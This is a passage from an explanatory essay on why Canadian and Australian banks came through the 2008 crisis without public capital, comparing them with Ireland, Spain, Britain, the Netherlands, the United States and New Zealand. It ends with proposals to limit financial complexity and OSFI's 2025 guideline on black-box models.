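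APRA later tested what would have happened without China's help. Laker describes a scenario, designed in 2009 with the central banks of Australia and New Zealand, in which Chinese growth slumped and commodity prices dropped. In this scenario, Australia's output fell by 3 per cent in the first year, unemployment reached 11 per cent, house prices fell by 25 per cent and commercial property prices fell by 45 per cent. The largest banks first ran the scenario through their own models. APRA then set common estimates of the damage, some harsher than the banks' own, and applied them to 20 institutions.

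None of the 20 banks failed or fell below the minimum Tier 1 ratio of 4 per cent. Their ratios fell by an average of 3.1 percentage points over three years. At the largest banks, most of the fall came from higher risk weights rather than losses. If a bank has $8 of capital and its risk-weighted assets rise from $100 to $140 because its borrowers look riskier, its ratio falls from 8 to 5.7 per cent without any losses.

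This is some of the best evidence that Australian banks did not depend entirely on China, but it has two weaknesses. The banks had already raised a lot of new capital by 2009. A fall of 3.1 points from the typical pre-crisis Tier 1 ratio of 7 to 8 per cent would have left a bank with 3.9 to 4.9 per cent. The scenario also made foreign borrowing more expensive, but Laker does not mention lenders refusing to lend, which was the danger in October 2008. On the other hand, the test assumed that banks would take no steps to protect themselves, such as cutting dividends or selling shares.

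Canada had less of this luck. It went into recession, and its central bank had less room to cut interest rates. The Bank of Canada's rate was already 3 per cent when it joined other central banks in a cut on 8 October 2008, while Australia's had been about 7 per cent earlier that year. Strong Chinese demand may explain much about Australia, but it can't be the main reason banks in both countries survived.

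### The timing of the crisis

In the discussion published with Remolona's comments, a participant at the Reserve Bank of Australia's 2011 conference argued that luck and timing had mattered. The participant said that low-quality structured products had begun to enter the Australian market just before Lehman failed, and that a later collapse might have done much more damage. Davis confirms that sellers were still marketing CDOs to a range of Australian investors.

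The participant compared this to the collapse of technology shares in the early 2000s, which also did Australia little harm because few technology companies had started there. If Australia regularly adopts risky new products later than the United States, its escape in 2008 was not entirely luck, although adopting late protects it only when a crisis comes before it catches up.

The timing of the housing cycle also helped. Another participant pointed out that Australian house price growth had slowed before the mid-2000s, so the crisis did not arrive at the peak of a boom. Davis finds that prices rose only modestly relative to wages after 2003. This was only partly luck, since the Reserve Bank had been warning about property borrowing and raising interest rates. Canadian prices, by contrast, kept rising until late 2008, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. When they fell, the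 Bank of Canada was cutting interest rates and CMHC was buying mortgages.

It is unclear whether Australian house prices were low enough to be safe. Davis cites research that found homes only slightly overvalued in 2008, but also an estimate by The Economist that they were 50 per cent overvalued at the end of 2010. If The Economist was right, the banks were still exposed to a housing crash, although none occurred. One conference participant thought that government help for first-home buyers had supported prices during the crisis, while another wanted more evidence before calling such policies a success.

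### How much support and luck explain

Government support best explains how Australian banks kept borrowing abroad. They had fewer deposits and liquid assets than Canadian banks, and nothing in their balance sheets explains why foreign lenders kept renewing such large loans after October 2008. Canadian banks had a large deposit base as well as government support, but they still needed central banks to replace some of their other funding.

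Loans and guarantees explain much less about why Canadian and Australian banks did not need public capital. American banks also had access to the Federal Reserve's emergency loans, and Citigroup received government guarantees, but Citigroup still needed public capital. Canadian and Australian banks did not, because they had lost less relative to their capital and profits. Their mortgages and capital rules, along with the mild downturn in Australia, better explain this difference.

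The banks' luck with the economy is harder to separate from good lending, because few borrowers default while they keep their jobs. APRA's test suggests that the Australian banks could have absorbed the loan losses from a severe recession, but perhaps not by a wide margin with the capital they held before the crisis.

The timing of the crisis matters most in judging the claim that supervisors kept complex products out. Canadian and Australian banks had made most of their mortgages under the same rules for years, so they would probably have held similar loans if the crisis had come later. But no rule stopped them from buying more CDOs, and in another two years CIBC or National Australia Bank might have bought enough to need a rescue.

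## Other countries with the same features and worse results

Four other countries shared features of Canadian or Australian banking but still had to rescue banks, so none of those features was enough on its own to keep banks safe. Ireland and Spain had plain property loans, Britain and the Netherlands had a few dominant banks, and Spain also had a supervisor with a reputation for toughness. New Zealand did little of the close inspection that many people consider essential, yet its large banks survived.

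### Ireland's ordinary property loans

Irish banks borrowed heavily abroad and lent the money to home buyers and property developers. *The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010) describes these loans as much less complex than the products behind the American crisis. Honohan was the governor of Ireland's central bank, and his team investigated at the finance minister's request. Irish house prices had been falling for more than 18 months when Lehman Brothers failed. The team concluded that two lenders, Anglo Irish Bank and Irish Nationwide, were by then well on the way to insolvency.

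Loans to developers can be hard to assess. Suppose a developer buys a site for €20 million with a €16 million bank loan. The developer borrows the other €4 million against another site, but the bank thinks it is the developer's own money, which would absorb the first losses. If land prices fall by 60 per cent, the first site is worth €8 million, the bank loses half its loan, and the developer has nothing left to contribute. An examiner could have found the weakness by asking where the €4 million came from. According to Honohan and colleagues, Irish supervisors did not examine such points in detail, so they did not realise how much a fall in property prices would hurt the lenders.

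The supervisor, known as the Financial Regulator, mostly checked whether banks had sound committees, procedures and risk models, and it trusted well-governed banks to stay safe. It had no more than two people supervising each major firm. Senior officials sometimes set aside their own staff's demands after banks approached them directly. The Financial Regulator wrote to one institution for years about serious weaknesses, but they were still there when the crisis came. Before 2008 it had never penalised a bank for breaking prudential rules.

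The Irish regulator spent much of its limited staff time on Basel II's complicated rules and risk models instead of reading loan files. Honohan's team thought such models were neither necessary nor effective for Irish banks' loans, which were simple enough for a supervisor to understand.

Like APRA, Irish officials ran stress tests, but the scenarios were too mild and none of the banks had a reliable model based on Irish data. The tests still gave reassuring results in the summer of 2008. In 2006, after a long internal debate, the authorities had modestly raised the capital required for mortgages that were large relative to the home's value, but they never seriously considered banning mortgages for the full price of a home. *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (2016), the report of an Oireachtas inquiry, criticised the almost universal belief, never seriously tested, that property would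 have a "soft landing". The IMF had encouraged this confidence with a favourable review of Irish finance in 2006, much like the one it gave Canada two years later.

Competition seems to have made Irish lending worse. The largest banks gradually lowered their lending standards because they feared losing customers to Anglo Irish and to British lenders. Ireland had two main banks, but newcomers could still threaten their profits, so they lacked the protection from competition that the charter-value argument requires.

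At the end of September 2008 the Irish government guaranteed the liabilities of its domestic banks, which eased their immediate shortage of cash. But some of the banks had lost more than their capital, and the guarantee put almost all of the cost on taxpayers (Whelan, 2025, *Reflections on the Irish Banking Crisis*). In late 2010 Ireland had to ask for international help and received an €85 billion rescue programme (Yale Program on Financial Stability, 2021). Australia guaranteed its banks' debts two weeks after Ireland did and earned fees, because its banks could repay what they owed.

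### Spain's precautions

Weak supervision explains less about Spain. The Bank of Spain later claimed that its supervisory measures before the crisis were among the toughest in Europe, according to Central Banking's *Bank of Spain was one of toughest pre-crisis regulators, report argues*. The bank was judging its own work, but it had developed several unusual tools against lending booms, which Fernández de Lis and García Herrero (2009) describe in *The Spanish Approach*.

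The best known of these measures was dynamic provisioning, which made banks set money aside in good years for losses they had not yet had. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans and expects to lose an average of 0.6 per cent a year over an economic cycle. In a boom year it loses only 0.1 per cent, so it puts the other 0.5 per cent, or €500 million, into a reserve. After six such years the reserve holds €3 billion. If losses then rise to 1.6 per cent a year, the bank covers 0.6 per cent from its income and 1 per cent from the reserve, which lasts three years. But if a property crash destroys 10 per cent of the value of the loans, the reserve covers less than a third of the loss.

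The Bank of Spain also discouraged off-balance-sheet vehicles by making banks hold capital against them much as if the banks still owned the assets. It was stricter than OSFI, which required no capital for the weaker kind of backup line. Spanish banks still used securitisation to raise money for property lending, but they had less reason to use it to avoid capital rules.

These tools helped at first. The FSB, an international body that monitors financial systems, found that the provisions had covered some of the early losses and given the authorities more time. Spain's supervision might easily have looked successful in 2009. But a second recession followed, bad loans kept rising, and in June 2012 the government asked for European money to rescue its banks. *The 2008–14 banking crisis in Spain* (Baudino, Herrera and Restoy, 2023) puts the total cost at about €80 billion, of which the state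 bore slightly less than three quarters. The Bank of Spain accepts in its own report that the provisions were too small.

Spain's worst losses were at its savings banks, or *cajas*. They had expanded quickly and held about half of the country's loans and deposits before the crisis, according to Santos (2014). They had no publicly traded shares, and regional and municipal governments effectively controlled them. The Bank of Spain supervised both the *cajas* and the two largest commercial banks, Santander and BBVA, which did not need rescuing. This suggests that ownership mattered, although Santander and BBVA also earned large profits abroad.

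Australia had similar trouble earlier. Two banks owned by state governments, in Victoria and South Australia, collapsed around 1990 after heavy losses on property and business loans. The Reserve Bank supervised them by agreement but had no direct legal power over them. State governments had left banking well before 2008, so Australia no longer had this weakness during the global crisis. This is not among the six usual explanations for its success.

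Maudos and Vives (2016) list other Spanish problems, including rapid credit growth, loans concentrated in property and too much wholesale funding. Spanish banks also met the Basel capital ratios with a growing share of hybrid securities, which are partly debt, while their assets became riskier. This fits the view that Canada's and Australia's strict definitions of capital mattered.

The IMF had warned officials about fast-growing housing credit and about how Spain governed and supervised its savings banks. Santos argues in *Antes del diluvio* that many of the main participants understood the imbalances, but that overconfidence in the Bank of Spain's safeguards made people complacent. If so, the safeguards, though sensible, may have weakened the will to act.

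Spain was also slow to respond once the losses appeared. According to the Elcano Royal Institute (2021), a Spanish think tank, officials merged weak savings banks with stronger ones, but these were not strong enough, and the mergers produced large weak banks whose shares private investors eventually refused to buy.

### Large banks in Britain and the Netherlands

A few large banks dominated both the British and the Dutch systems. In October 2008 the Dutch government put €10 billion into ING, which had bought American mortgage securities, and took over the Dutch business of the Belgian-Dutch group Fortis. In Britain, government-owned banks' share of bank assets rose from zero in 1999 to 26 per cent in 2010, after the rescue of the Royal Bank of Scotland. The British figures come from *Bank Regulation and Supervision in 180 Countries from 1999 to 2011* (Barth, Caprio and Levine, 2013), which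 also shows that concentration is common. In the median country, the five largest banks held 73 per cent of bank assets in 2011. Australia's four major banks held the same share in 2010, so Australian banking was only somewhat more concentrated than usual.

The OECD's *Competition and Financial Markets* (2009) argues that having a few dominant banks contributed to the crisis, because bankers and investors expected governments to rescue them. Defenders of the Canadian and Australian systems can reply that British and Dutch banks were large but not protected from takeover. In 2007 the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), Fortis and Santander jointly bought the Dutch bank ABN AMRO after a contest with Barclays, and the purchase badly weakened RBS and Fortis.

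Ownership limits like those in Canada and Australia would have protected ABN AMRO from the Royal Bank of Scotland's bid if the Netherlands had adopted them. The same limits in Britain would not have stopped the Royal Bank of Scotland from bidding, just as the four pillars policy did not stop National Australia Bank from losing money on HomeSide in the United States. A concentrated banking system is therefore not necessarily protected from takeovers, and neither concentration nor takeover protection prevents a bank from making a bad purchase abroad.

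The structure of supervision also does not distinguish the countries that fared well from those that fared badly. The Netherlands, like Australia, gave one body responsibility for banks' safety and another for their conduct, while in Britain one authority did both. A single bank supervisor, for which admirers of OSFI often praise Canada, was common. Barth and his co-authors found one in 126 of the countries they surveyed, and several in only ten.

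### New Zealand's reliance on disclosure

New Zealand's central bank relied mainly on disclosure and did little routine inspection. Banks regularly published detailed accounts, and their directors vouched for the accuracy of the figures. The idea was that banks would be careful because their directors faced legal penalties and investors could read the accounts.

*Bank Regulation and Supervision* (Barth, Caprio and Levine, 2002) compared 107 countries. It found that stable, successful banks were most closely associated with policies that forced banks to publish accurate information and gave private investors reasons to monitor them.

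New Zealand's four large banks remained sound, but they are a poor test of disclosure. Australia's four major banks owned them, as Tumbarello notes, and APRA supervised the parent groups. Like their parents, they relied on foreign lenders, and from October 2008 government guarantees supported them. Their survival might be due to disclosure, APRA, the Australian parents or the guarantees.

New Zealand's finance companies did much worse than its banks. These were small lenders, mostly locally owned, that raised money from ordinary savers and often lent it to property developers. Dozens collapsed from 2006 onwards. Like the banks, they had to publish information about themselves, but many savers could not judge the loans their money funded. One of the largest, South Canterbury Finance, had joined the government's guarantee scheme, so taxpayers had to repay its investors when it failed in 2010.

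### Eight countries compared

The table's last column lists sources in the same order as the entries, unless otherwise noted. "Public record" marks widely reported facts.

| Country | Products | Capital rules | Concentration | Supervisor | Funding | Outcome | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Plain mortgages | Leverage cap, targets above the Basel minimum | Six banks with over 90% of assets | Could act early | Mostly deposits | No public capital | Lascelles; Jackson; The Region; OSFI; Ratnovski and Huang; Arjani and Paulin |
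| Australia | Plain mortgages | No leverage cap, strict definitions of capital | Four banks with 65% of assets | Had to respond to bad ratings | About half wholesale | No public capital | Davis (first three entries); APRA; Tumbarello; Reserve Bank of Australia |
| New Zealand | Few CDOs | Conservative | Four large banks, all Australian-owned | Relied on disclosure | Heavy use of foreign markets | Large banks sound, finance companies failed | Tumbarello; public record for the supervisor and finance companies |
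| United States | Many subprime loans | Leverage limit for commercial banks only | Thousands of banks | Several agencies | Mixed, with very short loans at investment banks | Failures and public capital | Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland; *Regulatory Constraints on Leverage*; public record; Bordo and colleagues (two entries); Jackson |
| United Kingdom | Mortgage securities at many banks | No leverage cap | A few large banks | "Light touch" | Few deposits at some banks | Banks nationalised | Bell and Hindmoor; *Regulatory Constraints on Leverage*; public record (two entries); Jackson; Barth and colleagues |
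| Ireland | Plain property loans | Modest increase in 2006 | Two main banks, strong newcomers | Deferential | Heavy foreign borrowing | State rescue, then international aid | Honohan and colleagues; Yale Program on Financial Stability for the aid |
| Spain | Plain property loans | Extra provisions in good years | Savings banks with half of loans | Tough by its own account | Heavy wholesale borrowing | European aid in 2012 | Maudos and Vives; Fernández de Lis and García Herrero; Santos; Central Banking; Maudos and Vives (two entries) |
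| Netherlands | American mortgage securities at ING | No leverage cap | A few large banks | Split as in Australia | Large wholesale share | Public capital and nationalisation | Public record; *Regulatory Constraints on Leverage* for capital rules |

Several features often used to explain why Canadian and Australian banks fared better were not enough on their own to keep banks safe elsewhere. Banks got into trouble in Ireland and Spain despite selling simple products, in Britain and the Netherlands despite concentrated banking systems, and in the United States despite a leverage limit on commercial banks. Spain had a banking crisis even though its supervisor had good tools and its banks held extra reserves. Ireland's guarantee did not save banks that were already insolvent.

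Other features may have helped but were not essential, because some countries did well without them. Australia had no leverage cap, and Australian and New Zealand banks survived without the large deposit base that Canadian banks had. Canada's banks came through a recession, so continued economic growth was not essential either.

The table does not rule out careful lending as the main cause. Irish and Spanish loans were plain, but many were bad, and no country in the table had to rescue large banks that had lent carefully at home and bought few risky securities abroad. But people usually decide which loans were careless after seeing which ones defaulted, so evidence from before the crisis, such as the interest rate that lenders used to test whether borrowers could pay, is more convincing than a low default rate.

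### What larger studies found

A larger sample can help separate the effects of features that occur together in a few countries. In *Have more strictly regulated banking systems fared better*, OECD economists Ahrend, Arnold and Murtin (2009) used answers to more than 100 pre-crisis survey questions to score 40 countries on eight kinds of banking rule. They then looked at the share prices of 322 banks in 32 countries, allowing for how far other companies' shares had fallen. By early 2009 the average bank's shares were worth 59 per cent of their price two years earlier.

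Bank shares fell less in countries with stricter rules. The study estimated that bank shares in a country three quarters of the way up the ranking for strictness would have kept about 19 per cent more of their 2007 value than those in a country a quarter of the way up. In a separate test on 19 countries, rescue costs averaged 4 per cent of national output, and the same difference in strictness was associated with costs about 1.5 percentage points lower.

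The individual scores fit some explanations better than others. Countries with stronger supervisors had smaller falls in share prices, and countries with stricter capital rules had cheaper rescues. Countries with strict limits on who could open or own a bank did better on both measures, which gives some support to the argument about protected banks. But the study tested eight kinds of rule against several outcomes, so a few links could have appeared by chance.

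The scores also mostly measure rules on paper, so a country gets the same credit for a power whether its supervisor uses it every month or has never used it. *Prudential Regulation and Competition in Financial Markets*, the longer paper by Ahrend, Arnold and Murtin behind the study, acknowledges that information was incomplete on some areas that turned out to matter in the crisis.

Barth and his co-authors built a narrower measure of supervisors' legal powers. A country gets one point for each of 14 powers or duties, such as the power to suspend a bank's dividends, replace its directors or declare it insolvent. In earlier work they had found that more powers did not make banks more stable. In countries with weak democratic institutions, having more powers was associated with more corruption in lending.

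The OECD economists used a broader measure, which may be why their result seems to contradict this one. They also counted supervisors' staff and budgets, how often they inspected banks, and how well the law protected them from political interference. Legal powers may do little good unless a supervisor has the staff and independence to use them. Ireland's Financial Regulator, which had two people for each major firm and imposed no penalties before 2008, fits that explanation.

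Later studies give more support to the explanation based on capital. *Bank regulation and supervision in the context of the global crisis* (Cihak, Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues, 2013) used a World Bank survey of 143 countries and found that those with banking crises had looser and more complex definitions of capital than the others, and that their banks held less capital. This matches the contrast between Australia's strict definitions and Spain's hybrid securities.

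*Do bank regulation and supervision matter?* (Lee and Lu, 2015) examines how results changed as countries changed their rules, using a sample of 53 countries between 1999 and 2011. Unlike a comparison at a single date, this method removes the effect of lasting national differences, such as a cautious business culture. Stricter capital requirements went with fewer bad loans, and the findings also favoured monitoring by private investors. Countries may still have tightened their rules for reasons that affected bad loans directly, for example because a recent crisis had frightened both officials and bankers.

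### Too many explanations for so few countries

Many writers compare Australia and Canada with only the United States and Britain. Australia and Canada both blocked mergers among their biggest banks, and both had large resource industries, more common equity in their Tier 1 capital, and no large independent investment banks. Officials in both countries also remembered recent failures. The United States and Britain differed on most of these points, so nearly every explanation for the Australian and Canadian success appears to fit.

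Some features would match the results by luck. Suppose a researcher considers 20 features that have no effect on banks, and each country has an even chance of having each one. The chance that both successful countries have a given feature and both unsuccessful ones lack it is 1 in 16, so on average 1.25 of the 20 features would match the results perfectly.

With eight countries, the chance that a given feature matches the results perfectly by coincidence falls to 1 in 256, but this assumes the countries' results were independent, and they were not. Australian banks owned New Zealand's large banks, British lenders helped push down lending standards in Ireland, and the purchase of ABN AMRO damaged banks in several countries.

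The causes may also work only in combination. Plain loans make it easier for a supervisor to find problems, but that helps little if the supervisor doesn't review the loan files. Plain loans might then seem to have no effect on average across many countries, even though Canada would have done much worse without them. Six features that a country either has or lacks can combine in 64 ways, and eight countries can show at most eight of those combinations.

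People who ran the Australian system also thought several causes had reinforced one another. Ten senior regulators, central bankers, Treasury officials and financiers discussed the crisis in interviews in July 2010. Charles Littrell of APRA said that big banks very rarely fail without a recession, and that Australia had not had one. Laker pointed out that European banks, unlike Australian ones, had surplus savings and looked for higher returns in American securities. John Phillips, a former deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, thought relying on foreign lenders had made Australian banks more careful because they had to protect their credit ratings.

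Irish and Spanish banks also depended on foreign lenders, who kept financing the property booms in Ireland and Spain until it was too late. Phillips's argument that foreign lenders restrained Australian banks is plausible, but if they did, something else in Australia must have made the difference, perhaps APRA or the banks' memory of earlier losses.

Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems because more of the conditions stay the same. Australia already had four dominant banks in the early 1990s, when its banking industry lost about A$28 billion, much of it on commercial property. Concentration therefore cannot explain why the country did so much better in 2008. But by then Australia also had new supervisors, more cautious bankers, no state-owned banks and Chinese demand for its exports, so several explanations remain possible.

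## Whether finance can be kept simple enough to supervise

Most of what Canadian and Australian banks did before 2008 was simple enough for a supervisor to follow. If that helped them survive, other countries might want to limit their banks to business that supervisors understand. But neither OSFI nor APRA seems to have had such a policy.

### A by-product of other rules

Canada's five-year mortgage came from laws on deposit insurance and early repayment. The country's leverage cap limited the size of a bank's balance sheet relative to its capital, whatever assets the bank held. Australian banks bought few CDOs, perhaps because home loans already paid well. None of this required officials to understand individual financial products, and OSFI, Canada's bank regulator, left the job of judging them to each bank and its board.

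Laker acknowledged the limits of what APRA could do. In December 2010 he said supervisors "can never expect to be ahead of the market" on new products, though close supervision would help them keep up. He thought they should not only review each product to determine the right amount of capital but also watch how fast it was growing. He described Australia's exposure to structured credit as "fortunately only limited", which suggests luck more than policy.

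Both supervisors sometimes made opaque business more expensive. APRA raised the capital that banks had to hold against some low-documentation loans, and OSFI began to require capital for the riskier backup credit lines. But a bank willing to hold the capital could still do the business.

The crisis showed that banks with mostly simple business could survive a severe shock, but not that officials can keep a system simple when banks would profit from making it complex.

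### How officials could limit complexity

A ban is the bluntest way to keep finance simple. The Volcker rule, part of a 2010 American law, stops banks from trading for their own profit but lets them trade to serve customers. Suppose a bank buys $50 million of bonds because it expects clients to want them next week. If the clients stay away and the price rises, the bank makes the same profit as a speculator, and an examiner has to work out what the bank intended. A ban on a named product is easier to enforce. In 2021 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission stopped firms from selling binary options, all-or-nothing bets on a price, to ordinary investors. However, sellers can often redesign a product so that the ban no longer covers it.

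If banks needed approval before selling a product, the burden of proof would shift to them. An official who didn't understand the product could refuse approval until the bank explained it, whereas under ordinary supervision the official has to find something wrong with it before objecting.

In *License to Deal* (2012), the American law professor Saule Omarova proposed requiring firms to show that a complex product serves a real economic purpose, that they can manage it, and that it won't endanger the financial system. She drew on the example of American futures exchanges, which until 2000 had to convince officials that each new contract served an economic purpose.

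Eric Posner and Glen Weyl suggested a narrower test in *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2013). An agency like the one that approves medicines in the United States would approve a financial product if people were likely to use it more for insurance than for gambling. An airline that buys protection against a rise in the oil price is insuring itself, while two hedge funds that take opposite sides of the same contract are gambling.

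These tests could give different results. The leveraged contracts in Canada's commercial paper trusts might have passed Posner and Weyl's test, since banks used them to insure large holdings. The contracts should have failed Omarova's test, because the trusts had no money to meet a large collateral call. Under either proposal, regulators would also have no equivalent of a drug trial with several thousand patients, because nobody can test a security in that many financial crises.

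Officials can also leave an opaque product legal but require banks to hold more capital against it. The Basel rules written after the crisis require a bank to understand the risks of each securitisation it holds. If the bank cannot show that it understands them, the risk weight is 1,250 per cent. For a $10 million security with a normal weight of 20 per cent, the 8 per cent minimum requires $160,000 of capital. At 1,250 per cent it requires the full $10 million, so the bank can lose its whole investment without losing depositors' money.

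OSFI has taken a similar approach to crypto-assets. It sets capital requirements for them and limits a bank's total exposure to some types, according to Mondaq's *Federal Financial Services Regulatory Updates*. The exposure limit is a useful addition because it still works if OSFI has underestimated the risk.

Another option is to rely less on banks' own models. The Basel accord now includes a minimum leverage ratio and an "output floor", which limits how far a model can reduce a bank's risk-weighted assets. If the standard weights give $100 and the bank's model gives $55, the bank must use $72.50 under a floor of 72.5 per cent. APRA applies that floor in full. OSFI had reached 67.5 per cent by 2025, when it postponed further increases indefinitely because it was unclear when other countries would follow.

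### Why a simple rule might work better

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros made the best-known case for simple rules in the Bank of England's *The dog and the frisbee* (2012). A dog catches a frisbee by running so that the frisbee stays at a steady angle in its view, without calculating the flight path. Haldane and Madouros argued that rules of thumb can also help officials facing a complex financial system, and that complex regulation may be a poor way to control a crisis.

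Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose a bank sorts 100,000 loans into 200 categories of 500, and every loan has a 1 per cent chance of default in a year. A typical category will have about five defaults, but chance alone will often produce three or seven, which gives a measured rate of 0.6 or 1.4 per cent. One or two categories will probably have no defaults at all. A bank that trusts these figures will hold too little capital against the categories that had few defaults by chance, and will want to lend more in them. A single rate measured across all the loans would rarely fall outside the range of 0.94 to 1.06 per cent.

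The single rate ignores differences in risk between categories, so the more detailed method will do better with enough data. But the data that matter most for bank capital come from severe crises, and few banks have records of more than one or two.

Haldane and Madouros also tested how well different measures of capital predicted which banks failed. The blog Coffeehouse Economics (2012) pointed out that risk-weighted ratios had almost no explanatory power, while the plain leverage ratio combined with economic growth did much better. This seems to conflict with Huang and Ratnovski's finding that capital barely predicted falls in share prices, except among banks with very little of it. Low leverage may matter mainly because it keeps banks out of that range.

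The leverage ratio may also have predicted failure well partly because few countries enforced it. Before the crisis, most supervisors watched the risk-weighted ratio, so banks had a strong reason to make that ratio look good and little reason to improve their leverage. Now that leverage has a minimum too, banks can meet it by replacing safe assets with riskier ones, so the ratio may predict failure less well.

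Some readers took the paper as an argument for weaker supervision. In *U.K.'s Haldane*, Rehm noted that the Wall Street Journal had concluded that banks did not need more examiners. Rehm thought that people had widely misunderstood the speech. A leverage ratio is only as accurate as the asset values used to calculate it, so someone has to check those values. The two Alberta banks that failed in 1985 could have reported acceptable leverage for as long as they overvalued their loans.

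### Bad loans that nobody can find

A more radical argument for limiting complexity is that even the most skilled buyer or supervisor could not understand some products. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) argued in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* that derivatives can worsen the problem of sellers knowing more than buyers. Economists had usually thought that derivatives reduce this problem, because the seller can keep the riskiest part of a pool and sell the rest.

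The slides for *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives* give an extreme example. A contract that pays $1 million if the Dow Jones share index is above 11,000 in a year has a fair price of $1 million times the chance of that happening. If it instead pays only when the index matches the first five digits of a factor of a particular 10,000-digit number, a buyer has to factor the number to price the contract. No known computer can do that in a reasonable time, but a seller who built the number by multiplying two large primes already knows the factors.

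No bank would sell such a contract, but something similar can happen with ordinary mortgages. Boing Boing (2009) describes a seller who builds 1,000 CDOs from 1,000 classes of home loan and knows that a few classes are bad. Suppose 40 classes are bad, each CDO contains 50 classes, and the safest layer of a CDO loses money only if at least seven of the CDO's classes are bad. If the seller mixes the classes at random, each CDO gets two bad ones on average, and the safest layer loses money in only about three of the 1,000 CDOs.

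A dishonest seller can instead put eight bad classes into each of 40 chosen CDOs and spread the bad classes' remaining appearances thinly over the other 960. The safest layer then fails in all 40. But each bad class appears in about 50 CDOs, the same as a good one, so a buyer who counts how often each class appears will see nothing unusual. The buyer would have to find the group of 40 classes that appear together too often, and there are more than 10⁷¹ possible groups.

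Computer scientists know of no fast alternative to checking every group in the hard cases. The general task is a version of the densest-subgraph problem, which involves finding an unusually well-connected cluster in a large network. Even after the CDOs have lost money, the buyer may be unable to prove that the seller tampered with them.

The result assumes that the problem is as hard as it looks, which nobody has proved. The difficulty also concerns very large numbers of loans and securities, so an analyst might still solve a small case like this one. The argument shows that sellers could cheat in this way, but not that they did. Many buyers of CDOs before 2008 missed much simpler warnings, such as the falling quality of the loans.

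This also doesn't mean officials should ban CDOs. David Zuckerman replied in *Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010) that the problem can be largely avoided if sellers have to combine the loans in a certain way. His designs spread the classes so evenly that placing the bad ones cleverly barely changes the securities' value. A supervisor then only has to check that the seller followed the design, which is far easier than searching for tampering. For this kind of complexity, approval before sale would help more than hiring extra examiners.

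### What simplicity costs and what it misses

Some complex products make banks safer. If officials had banned derivatives because they were hard to understand, Australian banks could not have hedged their US dollar debts, and the fall in the Australian dollar in 2008 could have ruined some of them. Posner and Weyl's test would have allowed these hedges, but its success depends largely on whether officials can tell useful products from dangerous ones.

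A thoroughly simple system would also be expensive. Zelmer (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, considers separating the creation of money from lending. Some institutions might hold deposits and invest only in very safe assets, while others lend money from investors who accept the risk of loss. If depositors accept 2 per cent because they can withdraw at any time, but investors want 4 per cent, funding a $300,000 mortgage with investors' money costs $6,000 more a year. Zelmer, a former deputy head of OSFI, thinks such a system might be more stable and need less intrusive supervision.

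Simple assets can also ruin a bank. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had put much of its depositors' money into bonds. If a ten-year bond pays 1.5 per cent and market rates rise to 4 per cent, its price falls from $100 to about $80. A bank with $40 of such bonds in every $100 of assets would lose $8, enough to wipe out most of a typical American bank's capital. Any supervisor could do this calculation, but American rules did not make banks record the losses on such bonds, and the supervisors acted too slowly. Once depositors became worried, the bank lost almost 85 per cent of its deposits in two days, according to Zelmer.

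Laker found that Australian banks' bad assets in the crisis came mainly from commercial property loans, not structured credit. In mid-2010, bad loans were still below 2 per cent at Australian banks but between 5.5 and 48 per cent at the large Irish banks, whose business had been just as simple.

Limits on banks also give customers and investors a reason to go elsewhere. Suppose a new rule makes a bank hold an extra $50,000 of capital against a $1 million loan. If shareholders want a return of 10 per cent and the bank's creditors accept 5 per cent, the loan costs the bank another $2,500 a year. A lender outside the regulatory perimeter, meaning one the supervisor does not oversee, can keep charging the old price and take the business. Most of Canada's frozen commercial paper had come from such firms.

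Both supervisors are again worried about risks from non-bank institutions. In April 2026 OSFI ranked them the second-highest risk to the Canadian system and warned that hedge funds and private capital firms could destabilise the lenders it supervises, according to MPA's *OSFI flags nonbank lending risk, warns of potential destabilizing on other lenders*. In Australia, APRA is watching whether competition from non-bank lenders is weakening banks' lending standards, as Tchetchenian (2026) reports in *APRA warns banks against letting mortgage rivalry erode standards*.

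The hardest objection to answer is that supervisors may not realize when they don't understand a product. Officials in 2007 thought they understood Canadian commercial paper, and even knew about the clause that later let the banks refuse to lend. A policy of allowing only products that supervisors understood would probably have allowed this paper.

### Could small countries stay simple because others innovated?

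Canada and Australia make up a small part of world finance, and they may have been able to keep their own finance simple only because the United States and Britain took the risks. Canada was able to tighten its mortgage insurance rules in July 2008 partly because a year of American defaults had shown the dangers of loose lending. If every country waited to see how a product performed elsewhere, there would be no results to learn from.

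Australian banks also depended on complex markets abroad, because they usually hedged their US dollar debts through large international dealers. Without these dealers, the banks' simple mortgages would have been more expensive or riskier.

Small countries may have relied on others for useful inventions like currency hedging, but that doesn't explain most of the simplicity of their finance. Canada's home loans and branch banks were older than American subprime lending and didn't depend on it. The United States had made ordinary 30-year mortgages for decades and could have kept to them. Nobody gained much from pooling the middle layers of old CDOs to make new ones, so it is hard to argue that any country needed to try it. Even a large country could have rejected many of the products that failed in 2008.

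### Models that banks cannot explain

OSFI and APRA now face a similar choice about the models banks use to make decisions. An older lending model might add points for income and subtract them for missed payments, so the bank can explain any rejection. A machine-learning model may be what supervisors often call a black box, combining thousands of details in ways that even its developers cannot describe.

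OSFI's *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI consulted on a draft from November 2023 and, according to the law firm Blakes, published the final version on 11 September 2025. The new version covers insurers as well as the deposit-taking institutions covered by the 2017 version, and it applies to both artificial intelligence and traditional statistical models.

The guideline allows black-box models. Each institution rates the risk of its models and sets its own requirements for explainability, which can depend on a model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. Reviewers who did not build the model check whether its results are explainable enough for the intended use. If a model is a black box, the institution should consider other controls, such as limiting where it uses the model or holding extra capital. It can approve a model with known weaknesses if it compensates for them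 or if the people responsible justify using the model.

Many black-box models come from outside suppliers, and institutions asked OSFI how to govern these models. In the letter published with the guideline, Munipalle, an OSFI executive, replied that institutions should decide for themselves, based on how much risk they are prepared to take. OSFI offered no special treatment for suppliers that refuse to share documents. It also refused to give institutions a general grace period for checking suppliers' updates, though they may allow limited use of a model before they finish checking it.

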